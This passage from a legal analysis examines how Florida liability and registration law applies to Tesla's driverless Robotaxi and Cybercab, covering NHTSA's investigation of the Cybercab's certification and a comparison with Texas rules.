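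Tesla cannot meet the ownership condition if it owns the cars, as its terms of use indicate. Even if a court gave Tesla the other benefits of TNC status, Tesla could not rely on *Haddad*, whose broad reading applies only to companies that satisfy all three conditions. Jeff Brandes, a former state senator who sponsored the law, told Rabb that its goal was to make it "rock solid" that drivers are independent contractors, which is irrelevant to a company with no drivers.

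Losing the immunity only removes a defence, however, and an injured person still has to prove a claim under another rule to hold Tesla liable.

The answer could change if private owners put their own Teslas on the network. Tesla would not own those cars, but it might be their bailee while its software controlled them. A court would have to decide whether controlling a car remotely counts as possessing it. The immunity is also written for harm that occurs "while the driver is logged on", so it may not cover a car without a driver.

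### The dangerous instrumentality doctrine

Florida's courts have long made car owners pay for other people's negligent driving. In 1920 the state's Supreme Court considered a crash caused by an employee who had taken a company car on a personal errand. It held the company liable because it had entrusted a dangerous machine to the employee. Justice Couriel noted in *Bruce Kyle Emerson vs. Kyle Michael Lambert, et al* (2023) that Florida is now the only state that uses this rule, the dangerous instrumentality doctrine, to hold car owners responsible in most circumstances for another driver's negligence.

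The 1920 rule makes an owner who allows a car "to be used by another on the public highway" liable for the car's "negligent operation". If a Tesla employee drives a robotaxi remotely and carelessly hits someone, both conditions are met, because the employee is another person using Tesla's car with the company's permission. Both conditions are harder to apply when the software is driving.

Tesla could argue that it has not entrusted its car to anyone, because a company that runs its own software in its own car is using the car itself. It could add that a computer program is not "another" in the sense the court meant in 1920, and that negligence means a lack of reasonable care, which is a standard for people.

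An injured person could answer the point about negligence by comparing the car's driving with what a careful driver would have done. Running a red light is negligent by that standard, whatever controls the car. The point about "another" is harder to answer, but if nobody else was using the car, Tesla was, and it would still be liable for its own carelessness under ordinary negligence law.

The injured person would have to prove different things in each type of claim, though. Under the doctrine, showing that the car drove badly and that Tesla owned it would probably be enough. In an ordinary negligence claim, the lawyer would have to show that people at Tesla were careless, for example by sending cars out into a flood or releasing an update without enough testing. Most of the evidence for that would be in Tesla's records.

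Both sides could use *Emerson*, the Supreme Court's latest major decision on the doctrine. In that case, a young man driving a family car hit a motorcyclist. His father owned the car and was liable under the doctrine. The court held that his mother, who mainly used the car, was not also liable. It explained that the doctrine came from "a concern that a car's true owner not escape responsibility". That favours a claim against Tesla, which appears to own the cars and earns money from every trip. But the court declined to widen the group of people who could be liable, and stressed that the Legislature had often regulated this area. A cautious judge might leave driverless cars to the Legislature too.

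The doctrine's purpose fits a robotaxi fleet better than its wording does. Personal-injury firms differ in how firmly they rely on the doctrine. Wolf & Pravato's *Florida Self-Driving Car Accident Lawyer* presents the owner's responsibility as settled, while Smatko writes more cautiously that deploying the system "may constitute sufficient entrustment".

If the doctrine applies, Tesla's liability would have no statutory cap. Section 324.021 caps what an owner owes after lending out a car, and in *Emerson* it reduced the father's share to $600,000. But the cap protects only human owners, and it excludes vehicles that a business uses commercially in the ordinary course. Tesla would also have difficulty invoking the federal law that protects car rental companies from this kind of liability, because a Robotaxi passenger buys a ride and never takes possession of the car.

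### Defective software and converted cars

An injured person can also sue Tesla as the manufacturer. Product liability covers defects in a product's design or production and failures to warn of its risks. Such a claim avoids the dispute over who was driving, but the injured person must prove that the system was defective, and a single bad turn may not prove that. The software version in use during the crash also matters, because Tesla may have changed the software since.

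The largest Florida verdict against Tesla over its driving technology involved Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. In 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in a Model S in Key Largo when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killing Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend. A Miami jury awarded $243 million against Tesla in August 2025, and a federal judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. About $200 million of the award was punitive damages, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The appeal was still pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) recorded a brief urging the court to set the verdict aside.

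Tesla blamed McGee, but the jury found that the design and rollout of Autopilot had contributed to his inattention. Tesla could not blame an inattentive driver for a crash in an empty robotaxi. But the verdict is not evidence that the Robotaxi software is defective, because the jury considered how an older system affected a human driver.

Section 316.86 of the Florida Statutes, *Exemption from liability for manufacturer when third party converts vehicle* (2024), covers vehicles that a third party has converted into autonomous ones. The original manufacturer is not liable for defects that come from the conversion or the added equipment, but it remains liable for defects that were already in the vehicle.

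The defence does not help Tesla, because Tesla makes both the Model Y and its driving system. It is more relevant to Waymo's Jaguars. If Waymo's equipment caused one of them to hit a cyclist, Jaguar could ask a court to dismiss it from the case. Jaguar could not do so if the crash was caused by brakes that were faulty when the car left its factory. The section would not protect Waymo in either case.

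The defence dates from Florida's first autonomous-vehicle law, in 2012. *An Attempt To Control What Controls Itself*, Dahdah's 2019 article for defence lawyers, described how the state's motor vehicle department once explained liability using only this defence and the operator rule that House Bill 311 later replaced.

### A cyclist with $3 million in damages

Suppose an empty Robotaxi is driving to a pickup in West Miami with its automated driving system engaged. It turns right across a bicycle lane and hits a cyclist, whose medical bills, lost income and other losses total $3 million. A jury finds the cyclist 20% at fault for riding without a light.

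Florida reduces an injured person's damages by that person's share of the fault, as Wolf & Pravato note, and bars recovery if the share is more than half. The cyclist's 20% share reduces the $3 million in damages to $2.4 million. The no-fault benefits are small enough to ignore here.

The car is logged on, so its policy must provide at least $1 million. If Tesla is liable and has bought only the minimum, it owes the remaining $1.4 million itself. The table compares this with what a human ride-hailing driver's insurance would pay in the same crash, assuming the driver owns the car, carries only the minimum coverage and works for a company that meets the conditions in section 627.748(18).

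| Vehicle and stage | Minimum insurance pays | Remainder | Who owes the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi, on the way to a pickup | $1 million | $1.4 million | Tesla, if liable |
| Robotaxi, waiting | $1 million | $1.4 million | Tesla, if liable |
| Human driver, on the way to a pickup | $1 million | $1.4 million | The driver |
| Human driver, waiting | $50,000 | $2.35 million | The driver |

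Few ride-hailing drivers could pay $1.4 million, so a cyclist hit by an Uber might never collect most of the remainder. If a Robotaxi hit the cyclist, the defendant would have the money to pay, and the arbitration clause that riders accept in Tesla's terms would not apply to the cyclist.

But the cyclist would have to prove liability to collect even the first $1 million. The cyclist's lawyer would probably argue together that Tesla is liable for the turn as the car's owner, that it ran the service negligently, and that its software was defective. The ownership claim requires the least evidence about Tesla's engineering but is the most legally uncertain. If all three claims failed, the cyclist would receive only the no-fault benefits, even though the car plainly drove into the bicycle lane.

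Damages can be much higher than in this example. In *Emerson*, the jury valued the losses of the motorcyclist, who was left quadriplegic, at more than $27 million and found him 25% at fault. The net judgment was about $18.9 million, so a $1 million policy would have covered about 5% of it. Tesla could probably pay the rest of such a judgment, but section 627.749 sets the same minimum coverage for a small fleet operator that could not.

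As of December 2026, no Florida court appears to have ruled on an injury claim against a fully autonomous vehicle. Smatko found no reported trial or appellate decision as of 18 June, nearly five months after Waymo opened its Miami service to the public. A ruling on the owner claim may be years away. Abner's case took more than eight years from the crash to the appeal court's decision, and a company can postpone a first precedent further by settling its early cases.

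## The Cybercab and the rules for cars without a steering wheel or pedals

Tesla opened its Miami service with Model Ys, which have all the controls that federal safety standards require. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, which several of those standards call for. Tesla nevertheless certified that the car complies. NHTSA has been investigating that certification since September 2026. The outcome matters in Florida because the state's rules for registering autonomous vehicles rely on the certification.

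### The car and its first cities

Tesla unveiled the Cybercab in late 2024 and planned to build it without manual controls. In 2025, Tesla board chair Robyn Denholm acknowledged that the company would add a steering wheel and pedals if necessary. People later spotted test cars with both, according to Carscoops' *The Feds Might Let Robotaxis Skip The Steering Wheel*. Production began in February 2026, EVwire reported.

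Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), a manual for fire and rescue crews, describes the finished car as a two-door, two-seat coupe with level 4 automation. The car has cameras on the front fenders and no side mirrors. Tesla writes that it is "not typically equipped" with a steering wheel or pedals, so some Cybercabs may have them some of the time. NHTSA has since asked about this possibility.

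Commercial Cybercab service began in Austin on 3 September 2026 and in Dallas on 19 November, according to Schock. On 2 December Kothari reported that the Cybercab was still operating only in those two cities. Tesla had set 10 December for the launch in Miami, the Cybercab's first city outside Texas, in a teaser from its Robotaxi account. The teaser showed a gold Cybercab and the words "Cybercab Miami".

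No Cybercab had therefore carried paying riders in Florida by early December. It is less certain whether Tesla had tested one on the state's roads. The Road to Autonomy reported a couple of dozen Cybercabs with Florida plates near Miami's airport in July, but they were parked in a staging lot. Tesla probably did some testing before setting a date for public rides, but the sighting doesn't prove it.

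In mid-November, Tesla also began selling the Cybercab to select customers for $29,990 plus $299 a month for the driving system, according to *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale* (Sinkewicz, 2026). *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* (Klender, 2026) reports that buyers had to put down a non-refundable $1,000 and that Tesla planned the first deliveries for December. A buyer who keeps a Cybercab in Florida would have to register it, so the legal status of Tesla's certification could soon affect private owners too.

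### Standards written for a human driver

Most federal standards make sense in a car that nobody drives. A person in the left-hand seat of a Cybercab needs an air bag even without a steering wheel. The difficulty comes from standards that specify a part for a driver to use.

FMVSS 135, the brake standard for cars and other light vehicles, is the clearest case. It contains the sentence "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." Service brakes are the ones used in ordinary driving. Because the Cybercab has no pedals, it would not meet this requirement even if it could stop in half the distance the standard allows.

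FMVSS 111 requires mirrors that give the driver a view of the road behind. The Cybercab's driving system uses camera images of the road, so mirrors would not help it drive.

FMVSS 108, the lighting standard, covers turn signals, including the mechanism that switches the signal off as the steering wheel returns to centre. Software can switch the signal off instead, but if the rule requires the signal to cancel when the steering wheel rotates, a car without a steering wheel can't literally comply.

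In all three cases, a driverless car could achieve the rule's purpose by other means. The legal question is whether that is enough to comply with the rule.

### Self-certification, exemption and a change in the rules

Under part 567 of the federal motor vehicle regulations, a manufacturer certifies each new vehicle by attaching a label. The Cybercab's label is on the left door pillar. According to Basenor's *Cybercab Spotted With Federal Compliance Sticker*, Tesla certifies on the label that the car meets "all applicable" federal standards on safety, bumpers and theft prevention. Federal law prohibits a manufacturer from issuing a certificate if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in an important respect.

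Manufacturers normally self-certify every car they sell in the United States, as Stan (2026) pointed out in Tesla's defence in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. The dispute is about whether a manufacturer can self-certify a car that lacks equipment the standards specify.

A manufacturer whose car doesn't meet a standard can instead ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption under part 555. Teslarati reported in 2025, when the agency announced a faster application process, that these exemptions last two or three years. They cover up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer per year, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026).

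NHTSA can also change the standard itself. That takes longer, because the agency has to publish a proposal and consider comments, but the new rule applies to every manufacturer and has no production cap.

| Route | Who decides before the car is sold | Limit on numbers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification (part 567) | The manufacturer | None | Tesla used it for the Cybercab, and NHTSA is investigating |
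| Exemption (part 555) | NHTSA | 2,500 a year | Zoox has one |
| Amended standard | NHTSA for the rule, then the manufacturer for each car | None | NHTSA has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement |

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, has tried both self-certification and seeking an exemption. Its boxy vehicle has four inward-facing seats and no manual controls. In 2022 Zoox certified it as compliant with the existing rules, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The standoff lasted about two years, until Zoox agreed to seek an exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

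NHTSA granted the exemption on 30 July 2026. It allows Zoox to charge for rides once it has any state and local approval it needs, according to *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Associated Press, via WDBO, 2026). Before the exemption, Zoox's rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco were free, and by its own count it had carried more than half a million people. The Associated Press reported that the exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles over the next two years, while Axios reported a limit of 2,500 a year. Both could be right if the law allows 2,500 a year and NHTSA set Zoox a lower limit.

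NHTSA has said that Tesla did not apply for an exemption. In April 2026 someone on X asked Tesla's Lars Moravy whether the cap of 2,500 vehicles a year would apply to the Cybercab, and he answered "No." The cap explains much of Tesla's decision not to apply. Basenor reported that Tesla planned to build hundreds of Cybercabs a week. At 250 a week, Tesla would reach the cap in ten weeks.

If Tesla's certification stands, Zoox, which asked for permission, will have a production limit and Tesla will not. That would give other manufacturers a reason to stop asking for permission. If NHTSA rejects the certification, Tesla will have built many cars that it may not be able to sell or put into service.

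### NHTSA's proposal on brake pedals

In late June 2026, about a week before the Miami launch, the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. The cars would still have to stop within the same distances as other cars, and EVwire reported that manufacturers would prove this through alternative tests. NHTSA would keep its power to investigate defects and order recalls, and it is separately working on performance requirements for how automated vehicles behave in traffic.

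The need for alternative tests suggests that the brake pedal is part of how testers show that a car can stop, as well as a control for the driver. If NHTSA removed only the sentence about foot control, there would be some doubt about how to test the brakes of a car without a pedal.

Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, supports the change. According to Carscoops, he told CNBC in July that it "doesn't make any sense" to require manual controls in a car that no human is meant to drive.

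The proposal was still pending at the end of July, and NHTSA does not appear to have adopted it by early December. It is one of eight rule changes the agency has begun over the past year, including others on windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors. In September NHTSA said that it expected to finish this work "in the coming months" and that until then "existing standards remain in force". Even after a final rule on brake pedals, Tesla would therefore still have to deal with the rules on mirrors and turn signals until NHTSA changed those too.

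### The federal investigation

NHTSA opened its investigation on 3 September, the day the Cybercab entered service in Austin. The investigation is an audit query (AQ26002), which means the agency is examining how Tesla reached its conclusions and has not yet decided whether they were wrong. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the one-page opening document, gives an estimate of 1,000 vehicles, although Tesla had started in Austin with "a small number".

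According to that document, Tesla told the agency that the cars met "all applicable" federal standards and that it planned to expand to more locations. NHTSA wrote that the vehicles "lack permanently attached, conventional manual controls" and that it would examine Tesla's process and technical data, including how far the certification depended on treating some standards as inapplicable to the Cybercab.

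A week later the agency went further. On 10 September it sent Tesla a special order, which is a legal demand, with 21 requests for information. A responsible officer of the company had to swear that the answers were complete and accurate. Failing to answer fully and truthfully could cost Tesla up to $139 million, according to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*. Several of the requests, as described by Lambert and in Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal*, go to the centre of the dispute:

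- Requests 5 to 7 are about temporary controls. NHTSA wanted to know whether a person can drive the car with controls attached, whether Tesla relied on such controls when it certified the car, and for which standards. If it did, Tesla had to explain how it could lawfully remove them afterwards.
- Request 9 covers unfavourable evidence. Tesla had to hand over any information indicating that the car fails a standard, even from a test that Tesla considered invalid.
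- Request 10 asks which standards Tesla thinks do not apply to a car with no driver.
- Request 19 quotes the rule on foot-operated brakes and asks for a detailed explanation of how the Cybercab meets it.

The original deadline was 30 September. Tesla asked for another eight weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). Tesla responded, but its public filing consists of one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

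Companies often ask regulators to keep test data and designs confidential, but a list of the standards Tesla considers inapplicable, with its legal reasons, is hard to describe as a trade secret. Although NHTSA presumably has the full answers, withholding the list prevents outsiders, including Florida officials, from assessing the argument on which the certification depends.

NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion to its audit query by early December. Meanwhile, Tesla started service in Dallas, opened orders to private buyers and set the date for Miami. An open query does not stop a manufacturer from building, selling or operating the vehicle.

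Before the launch, Moravy told investors that Tesla had "a great relationship" with Morrison and had been "open and honest" with the agency for years about its plans, Axios reported. He added that he did not want to say the two were "in lockstep". When the investigation opened, Morrison said that NHTSA supports automated vehicles but must "ensure that all of our laws are followed".

### Tesla's case for its certification

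Because Tesla has not published its reasoning, its argument has to be pieced together from press accounts and from NHTSA's questions. DaSilva (2026), in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*, described Tesla's position as being that the federal rules on manual controls do not cover the car. Gear Live (2026) put it more simply: in Tesla's view, a rule about a brake pedal can't bind a car that has no brake pedal. Set out in full, the argument probably has four premises:

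1. A manufacturer has to certify only that a car meets the standards that apply to it.
2. Requirements for a foot brake, mirrors and similar equipment exist to serve a human driver, so they apply only to cars that have one.
3. The Cybercab does not have a human driver, because its automated driving system does all the driving.
4. The Cybercab meets all the remaining requirements.

If all four are true, the certificate is accurate and Tesla does not need an exemption.

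The safest premise is that a car must meet only the standards that apply to it. The certification label and NHTSA's own documents both use the word "applicable", and a car doesn't have to meet the standard for school bus seats. The objection is that each standard defines which vehicles it covers, so a manufacturer can't choose which standards apply. FMVSS 135 defines its scope by vehicle type and weight. It includes passenger cars and has no exception for those without a driver.

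The weakest part of Tesla's case, at least for brakes, is its premise about the purpose of the rules. Tesla is right that the brake standard was written with a human foot in mind. But "shall be activated by means of a foot control" is an unconditional equipment requirement, and courts and agencies don't usually drop a clear requirement because its original reason no longer applies. NHTSA reminded Tesla in the special order that a manufacturer cannot certify compliance with this provision if the car has no foot-operated service brake.

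Tesla also has to decide how much of the brake standard to treat as inapplicable. If none of the standard applies, no federal rule governs how quickly a Cybercab must stop, which a carmaker would be reluctant to argue. If only the sentence about foot control doesn't apply, Tesla has to explain why that sentence can be separated from a standard that was written as a whole.

NHTSA's proposal adds to the difficulty, because an agency would have little need to remove the pedal requirement for driverless cars if it had never applied to them. Tesla could reply that agencies sometimes amend a rule to remove doubt about what it already means, and that Morrison himself thinks manual controls make no sense in such a car. That reply is somewhat persuasive, but Morrison was explaining why the rule should change, and NHTSA has maintained since September that manufacturers must still follow the existing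 rule.

Zoox made a similar argument and gave it up, but that is limited evidence that the argument was wrong. No court ruled on it, and a company can settle with its regulator to avoid a slow, expensive dispute even if it might have won.

The temporary controls cast doubt on the premise that the car has no human driver. If employees can plug in a steering wheel and pedals and drive a Cybercab around a factory or onto a trailer, a human sometimes drives it. NHTSA could argue that the standards for human drivers apply to any car that a human can drive. Tesla could respond that the standards aren't meant for moving a car around private property, and that the production car carries passengers only when the software is driving. Whether the premise holds depends on facts that Tesla has given to NHTSA but not to the public.

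The last premise, that the car passes everything else, depends on test results. Tesla's own certificate is the only public evidence for it, and no public evidence contradicts it.

Temporary controls might also give Tesla a different defence for some standards. It could have certified the car with a brake pedal attached to meet the requirement, then removed the pedal. This would avoid the argument about which standards apply. But federal law prohibits a manufacturer from making required safety equipment inoperative, and removing the pedal would do that. Carscoops noted that the special order does not establish that Tesla certified the car this way.

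NHTSA has the better argument about the brake pedal under the current wording, but it may never have to prove its case. If the agency adopts its proposal before it finishes the investigation, it could see little point in pursuing a carmaker for leaving out a part that the rules no longer require. Axios suggested that Tesla may be counting on this.

### What a federal finding would do to registration in Florida

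The Cybercab is in one respect an easier case than the Model Y under Florida law. It has no steering wheel, so Tesla plainly designed it to work without a human operator. A critic could dispute that about the Model Y, which has a steering wheel and whose owners must supervise similar software.

The same feature causes a problem under section 319.145. Under subsection (1)(a), in the Florida Senate's text, the car must "have been certified" under part 567 when federal law requires it, with a label that refers to any exemption.

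The law's text is settled on this point, and it is enough to decide the Cybercab's position while the investigation is open. Tesla has certified the car, so it meets the condition. Florida does not delay registration until NHTSA agrees with the manufacturer, and this section does not require the clerk who processes the papers to study the brake standard.

The section does not mention a finding against the manufacturer, so the effect of one against Tesla is a matter of interpretation. Tesla could argue that the words "have been certified" refer to something the manufacturer did in the past, which a later finding doesn't change. This reading also fits the way registration works for other cars. Manufacturers regularly discover that a model breaks some federal standard, for example because a warning light is the wrong size, and owners keep their registrations while the company arranges a repair.

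Florida could reply that the certification must also be "in accordance with federal regulations". Federal law prohibited Tesla from issuing the certificate if it had reason to know that the certificate was false, and a prohibited certificate arguably doesn't count. This argument would be much stronger if NHTSA found that Tesla had been careless or dishonest. If the agency instead concluded that Tesla had misread the word "applicable" but believed its own reading, the certificate would have been mistaken but not improper. Tesla could also argue that the ban on false certificates comes from an act of Congress, while section 319.145 refers only to the regulations in part 567.

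Tesla's reading is probably the better one for cars already registered. Even if Florida's reading prevailed, FLHSMV would have to go to court or find another provision of state law that lets it cancel registrations.

New cars would be treated differently, mainly because of federal law. Companies may not sell a vehicle that breaks a federal standard or introduce it into interstate commerce. In a 2025 notice about some Ford vehicles, NHTSA reminded distributors and dealers that once Ford had told them of the problem, they could not sell or deliver affected cars still under their control. Tesla builds the Cybercab in Texas. After a finding that the Cybercab breaks a federal standard, sending more of them to Miami would be risky even if Tesla kept ownership of every car, because the ban also covers introducing them into interstate commerce.

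The table sets out how the certification condition would apply in four situations.

| Federal position | Florida's certification condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA is still investigating | Met | Text |
| NHTSA finds that the car breaks a standard | Probably still met by cars already certified, while federal law would block new ones | Interpretation |
| NHTSA grants Tesla an exemption | Met, if the label refers to the exemption | Text |
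| NHTSA drops the brake-pedal requirement | Easier to meet for cars built afterwards | Interpretation |

The last row covers only later cars because a manufacturer certifies a vehicle to the standards in force when it was built. Unless NHTSA provided otherwise, a new brake rule in 2027 would not retroactively make a Cybercab built in September 2026 compliant. Hundreds of cars could remain noncompliant, although NHTSA might see no reason to act.

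A finding could also help someone injured by a Cybercab in Florida, but only if the missing equipment contributed to the crash. If the car ran a red light because its software misread the signal, the missing mirror would prove very little. The finding would matter more if the brakes failed to respond to the software and a passenger had no pedal to press.

### Whether a car without controls can obey Florida traffic law

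Section 319.145(1)(b), which does not depend on NHTSA, requires a car registered in Florida to be capable of operating in compliance with the state's traffic and motor vehicle laws "regardless of whether the vehicle is operating with the automated driving system engaged". A Model Y can do this with the system on or off, since a person can drive it when the system is off, but no one sitting in a Cybercab can drive it with its system off.

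On a strict reading, the Cybercab fails this condition, which must be met whether the system is engaged or disengaged, because nobody can drive the car with the system disengaged. A Florida official who took this view could refuse to register any vehicle without manual controls, even one with a federal exemption.

A more lenient reading starts from the words "the vehicle is operating". Under this reading, a car must be able to obey the law in each way it operates, whether that is one way or two. The phrase still has an effect, because it stops a manufacturer from selling a car that drives lawfully by software but is unsafe when a person drives it.

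The rest of the statute supports the lenient reading. Section 316.85 allows a fully autonomous vehicle to operate with nobody in it, so it would be odd for the Legislature to require a steering wheel. Subsection (1)(a) also provides for cars with federal exemptions, and a car without manual controls is an obvious candidate for one. The exemption provision doesn't settle the question, however, because NHTSA can also exempt vehicles from standards unrelated to controls. No Florida court or agency appears to have ruled on it.

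Tesla might be able to satisfy even the strict reading. NHTSA's phrase "permanently attached" and Tesla's own "not typically equipped" both suggest that a Cybercab can be fitted with controls. Subsection (1)(b) concerns what the car is capable of and does not require the controls to be on board. An official might still doubt that a car is capable of something it can do only after a technician installs the controls. The controls would also have to be good enough for public roads, since a device for moving the car around a factory yard would not show that it can obey a speed limit, signal a turn and stop for a pedestrian.

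This defence would help Tesla meet a strict reading of Florida's condition, but the easier it is for a person to drive a Cybercab with attached controls, the harder it becomes for Tesla to argue to NHTSA that standards for human drivers are irrelevant to the car. Tesla would do better to rely on the lenient reading in Florida, which needs no temporary controls.

Tesla told Senator Markey that its staff can take over its robotaxis in general remotely. If they can do this with a stranded Cybercab, a human can operate it with the automated system disengaged, though never faster than 10 miles per hour. Driving that slowly might be lawful on a quiet street, but on a highway it would be hard to describe as complying with traffic law, so remote control at this speed is at best a partial solution.

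Tesla could also argue that a Cybercab with its system off is a parked car, which breaks no speed limit. According to its emergency guide, the Cybercab is meant to stop driving itself and park if a door opens or a passenger's seat belt comes undone. But a parked car is not being operated, so this argument works only for someone who already accepts the lenient reading.

Without a steering wheel or pedals, a Cybercab can be harder to move after a breakdown. If a Model Y's driving system fails on the causeway to Miami Beach, a police officer or a Tesla employee may be able to get in and drive it away. A Cybercab in the same place would need remote help or a tow truck. Florida separately requires the car to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, which would bring it to a safe stop but might not clear the lane.

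Florida's condition also applies while the system is engaged, which gives the Cybercab no special advantage or disadvantage. On 9 October NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, both Model Ys and Cybercabs, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The evidence is thin so far. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records four reports, three of them social media videos supplied with the petition, and no crashes. NHTSA had not yet decided whether to investigate. If the allegation proved true across the fleet, it would be a more serious problem under subsection (1)(b) than the missing steering wheel, because the cars would be breaking a traffic law in ordinary service.

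### When federal rules take priority

Under subsection (4) of section 319.145, NHTSA's regulations "shall supersede this section when found to be in conflict with this section". The subsection does not specify who must find the conflict, but in a lawsuit the court would.

The clause covers regulations. A proposed rule is not yet a regulation, and an audit query or special order is not one either, so none of NHTSA's 2026 actions on the Cybercab displaces any part of Florida's section. It is less clear whether an exemption would, because NHTSA grants it under a regulation but the grant is a decision about one manufacturer.

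If NHTSA adopts the brake-pedal rule in 2027 and a Florida official then refuses to register a Cybercab because no human can drive it, Tesla could argue that the state is in effect demanding a brake pedal that federal regulations no longer require. The official could answer that the new rule only removes a federal requirement and does not give anyone a right to register a car in Florida. Tesla would probably win on the separate ground of federal preemption, because the revised rule would still govern how these cars brake.

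Tesla can't make that argument yet. The federal brake standard (FMVSS 135), as currently worded, and the strict reading of Florida's condition both point towards requiring a control that a person can use, so there is no conflict for the clause to resolve.

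## How the Texas rules compare

Tesla opened Robotaxi in Austin on 22 June 2025, just over a year before it opened in Miami. At the time, Texas, like Florida, let companies run driverless cars without applying for permission. The governor had approved a stricter law two days earlier, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex, but companies did not have to meet its main requirements until 28 May 2026. Tesla has operated under both the old and new Texas rules, and Florida's rules are closer to the old ones.

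### The 2017 law

Senate Bill 2205, which became law in June 2017, put the state's rules for driverless cars in subchapter J of chapter 545 of the Transportation Code. The text in Justia's *Section 545.454. Automated Motor Vehicle Operation* (2023) let an "automated motor vehicle", roughly the Texas equivalent of Florida's fully autonomous vehicle, operate "regardless of whether a human operator is physically present". FindLaw's *Automated Motor Vehicle Operation* lists five conditions for using one on a highway:

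- The car had to be capable of obeying Texas traffic law.
- It had to have a recording device installed by the manufacturer of the car or of the driving system.
- Its automated driving system had to comply with federal law, including the federal safety standards.
- It had to have a Texas title and registration.
- It had to have the liability insurance that state law required, or equivalent self-insurance.

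Subchapter J did not require a company to send anyone proof of these things. An owner could identify a car to the state as automated but did not have to.

Two of the Texas conditions went further than Florida's. Florida's autonomous-vehicle sections do not require a recorder, and some of their conditions may not cover cars with plates from another state. Florida was more explicit about breakdowns, listing the ability to reach a minimal risk condition as a separate requirement. Texas covered this in its definition of an automated driving system, which had to be able to perform "any fallback maneuvers necessary to respond to a failure of the system".

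The 2017 law also stopped cities and state agencies from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" on how the cars operated. Austin could not have required a permit in June 2025, and the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) could not require one until the Legislature changed the law.

Texas was clearer than Florida about who was responsible for the software. Its traffic law treated the owner of the automated driving system as the operator, whether or not the owner was in the car. If one of the first Austin robotaxis ran a red light, Tesla was presumably the operator. Florida makes the engaged system itself the operator and does not specify who receives the ticket.

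The safety monitors in those first cars raised the question of whether the system met the definition. It had to be capable of driving "without any intervention or supervision by a human operator", and Tesla was paying people to supervise it. But the law defined a human operator as a person in the car who controlled the entire driving task, and a monitor in the passenger seat did not. Tesla could also say that it used monitors as a precaution, not because the system needed them. The wording favoured Tesla, although the use of monitors was some evidence that the company did not fully trust the software.

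In 2021 the Legislature passed House Bill 3026, which would later help the Cybercab. According to TxDOT's *Current Texas laws*, it exempts cars designed to be driven only by an automated driving system from state equipment rules that support a human driver and are irrelevant to an automated one. It does not change the federal standards.

### The 2025 law and its authorisation

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* rewrote subchapter J. It would have taken effect immediately if two-thirds of the members of each house had voted for it. The House passed it 96 to 42, four votes short of two-thirds of its 150 members, so it took effect on 1 September 2025.

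Companies did not have to comply with the new subchapter J until 28 May 2026, 90 days after the state's rules under it took effect on 27 February. TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026), a press release of 2 June, confirms that enforcement had begun.

A company now needs an authorisation from TxDMV to carry passengers or goods commercially in an automated motor vehicle without a "human driver". The act defines a human driver as a person in the vehicle who controls all or part of the driving. A monitor who only watches does not count. TxDMV told the City of Austin that a remote employee does not count either, in *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025), which contains its rules and replies to public comments. The requirement applies whether or not the automated driving system is engaged, so Texas avoids a gap that affects several Florida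 rules when an employee takes over remotely. Private owners do not need an authorisation for personal trips.

In a short application, the company gives its contact details and the identification number, year, make and model of each car. The company or the manufacturer also signs a statement that every car meets six conditions. Five are close to the 2017 conditions. The sixth is that if its driving system fails, the car can reach a minimal risk condition, which Texas defines as a "stable and stopped condition".

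The company must also certify that it has given the Texas Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews. The plan must explain how to contact the company's support staff, move and tow the car safely, and tell whether the system is engaged. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 such plans, including one for Tesla Robotaxi. Austin asked TxDMV to also require classroom and hands-on training for local crews before a launch, but the department replied that it had no authority to do so.

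If the application is complete, TxDMV "shall approve" it. The authorisation is free and does not expire. The holder has 30 days to report important changes, and TxDMV counts adding a car as such a change.

The act also made the engaged system the operator, as in Florida, but any citation goes to the authorisation holder, or to the owner if the car is not operating under an authorisation. After a collision, the car, someone acting for it or a human driver must carry out the usual duties under Texas crash laws, but Florida exempts driverless cars from some of those duties.

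TxDMV's guidance to police, *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), defines the operator as whoever "causes the Automated Driving System to engage", much like the definition Florida abandoned in 2019. The guidance seems to be about responsibility for the authorisation, and the statute prevails on traffic violations, but an officer who relied on the guidance might look for the wrong party to cite.

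Texas now defines a company that arranges paid rides in automated vehicles through its digital network as a transportation network company and expressly allows it to own the cars, but it is unclear whether Tesla has that status in Florida. The Texas act also waives the usual four-door rule for automated vehicles, which matters to Tesla because the Cybercab has two doors.

### Penalties, suspension and revocation

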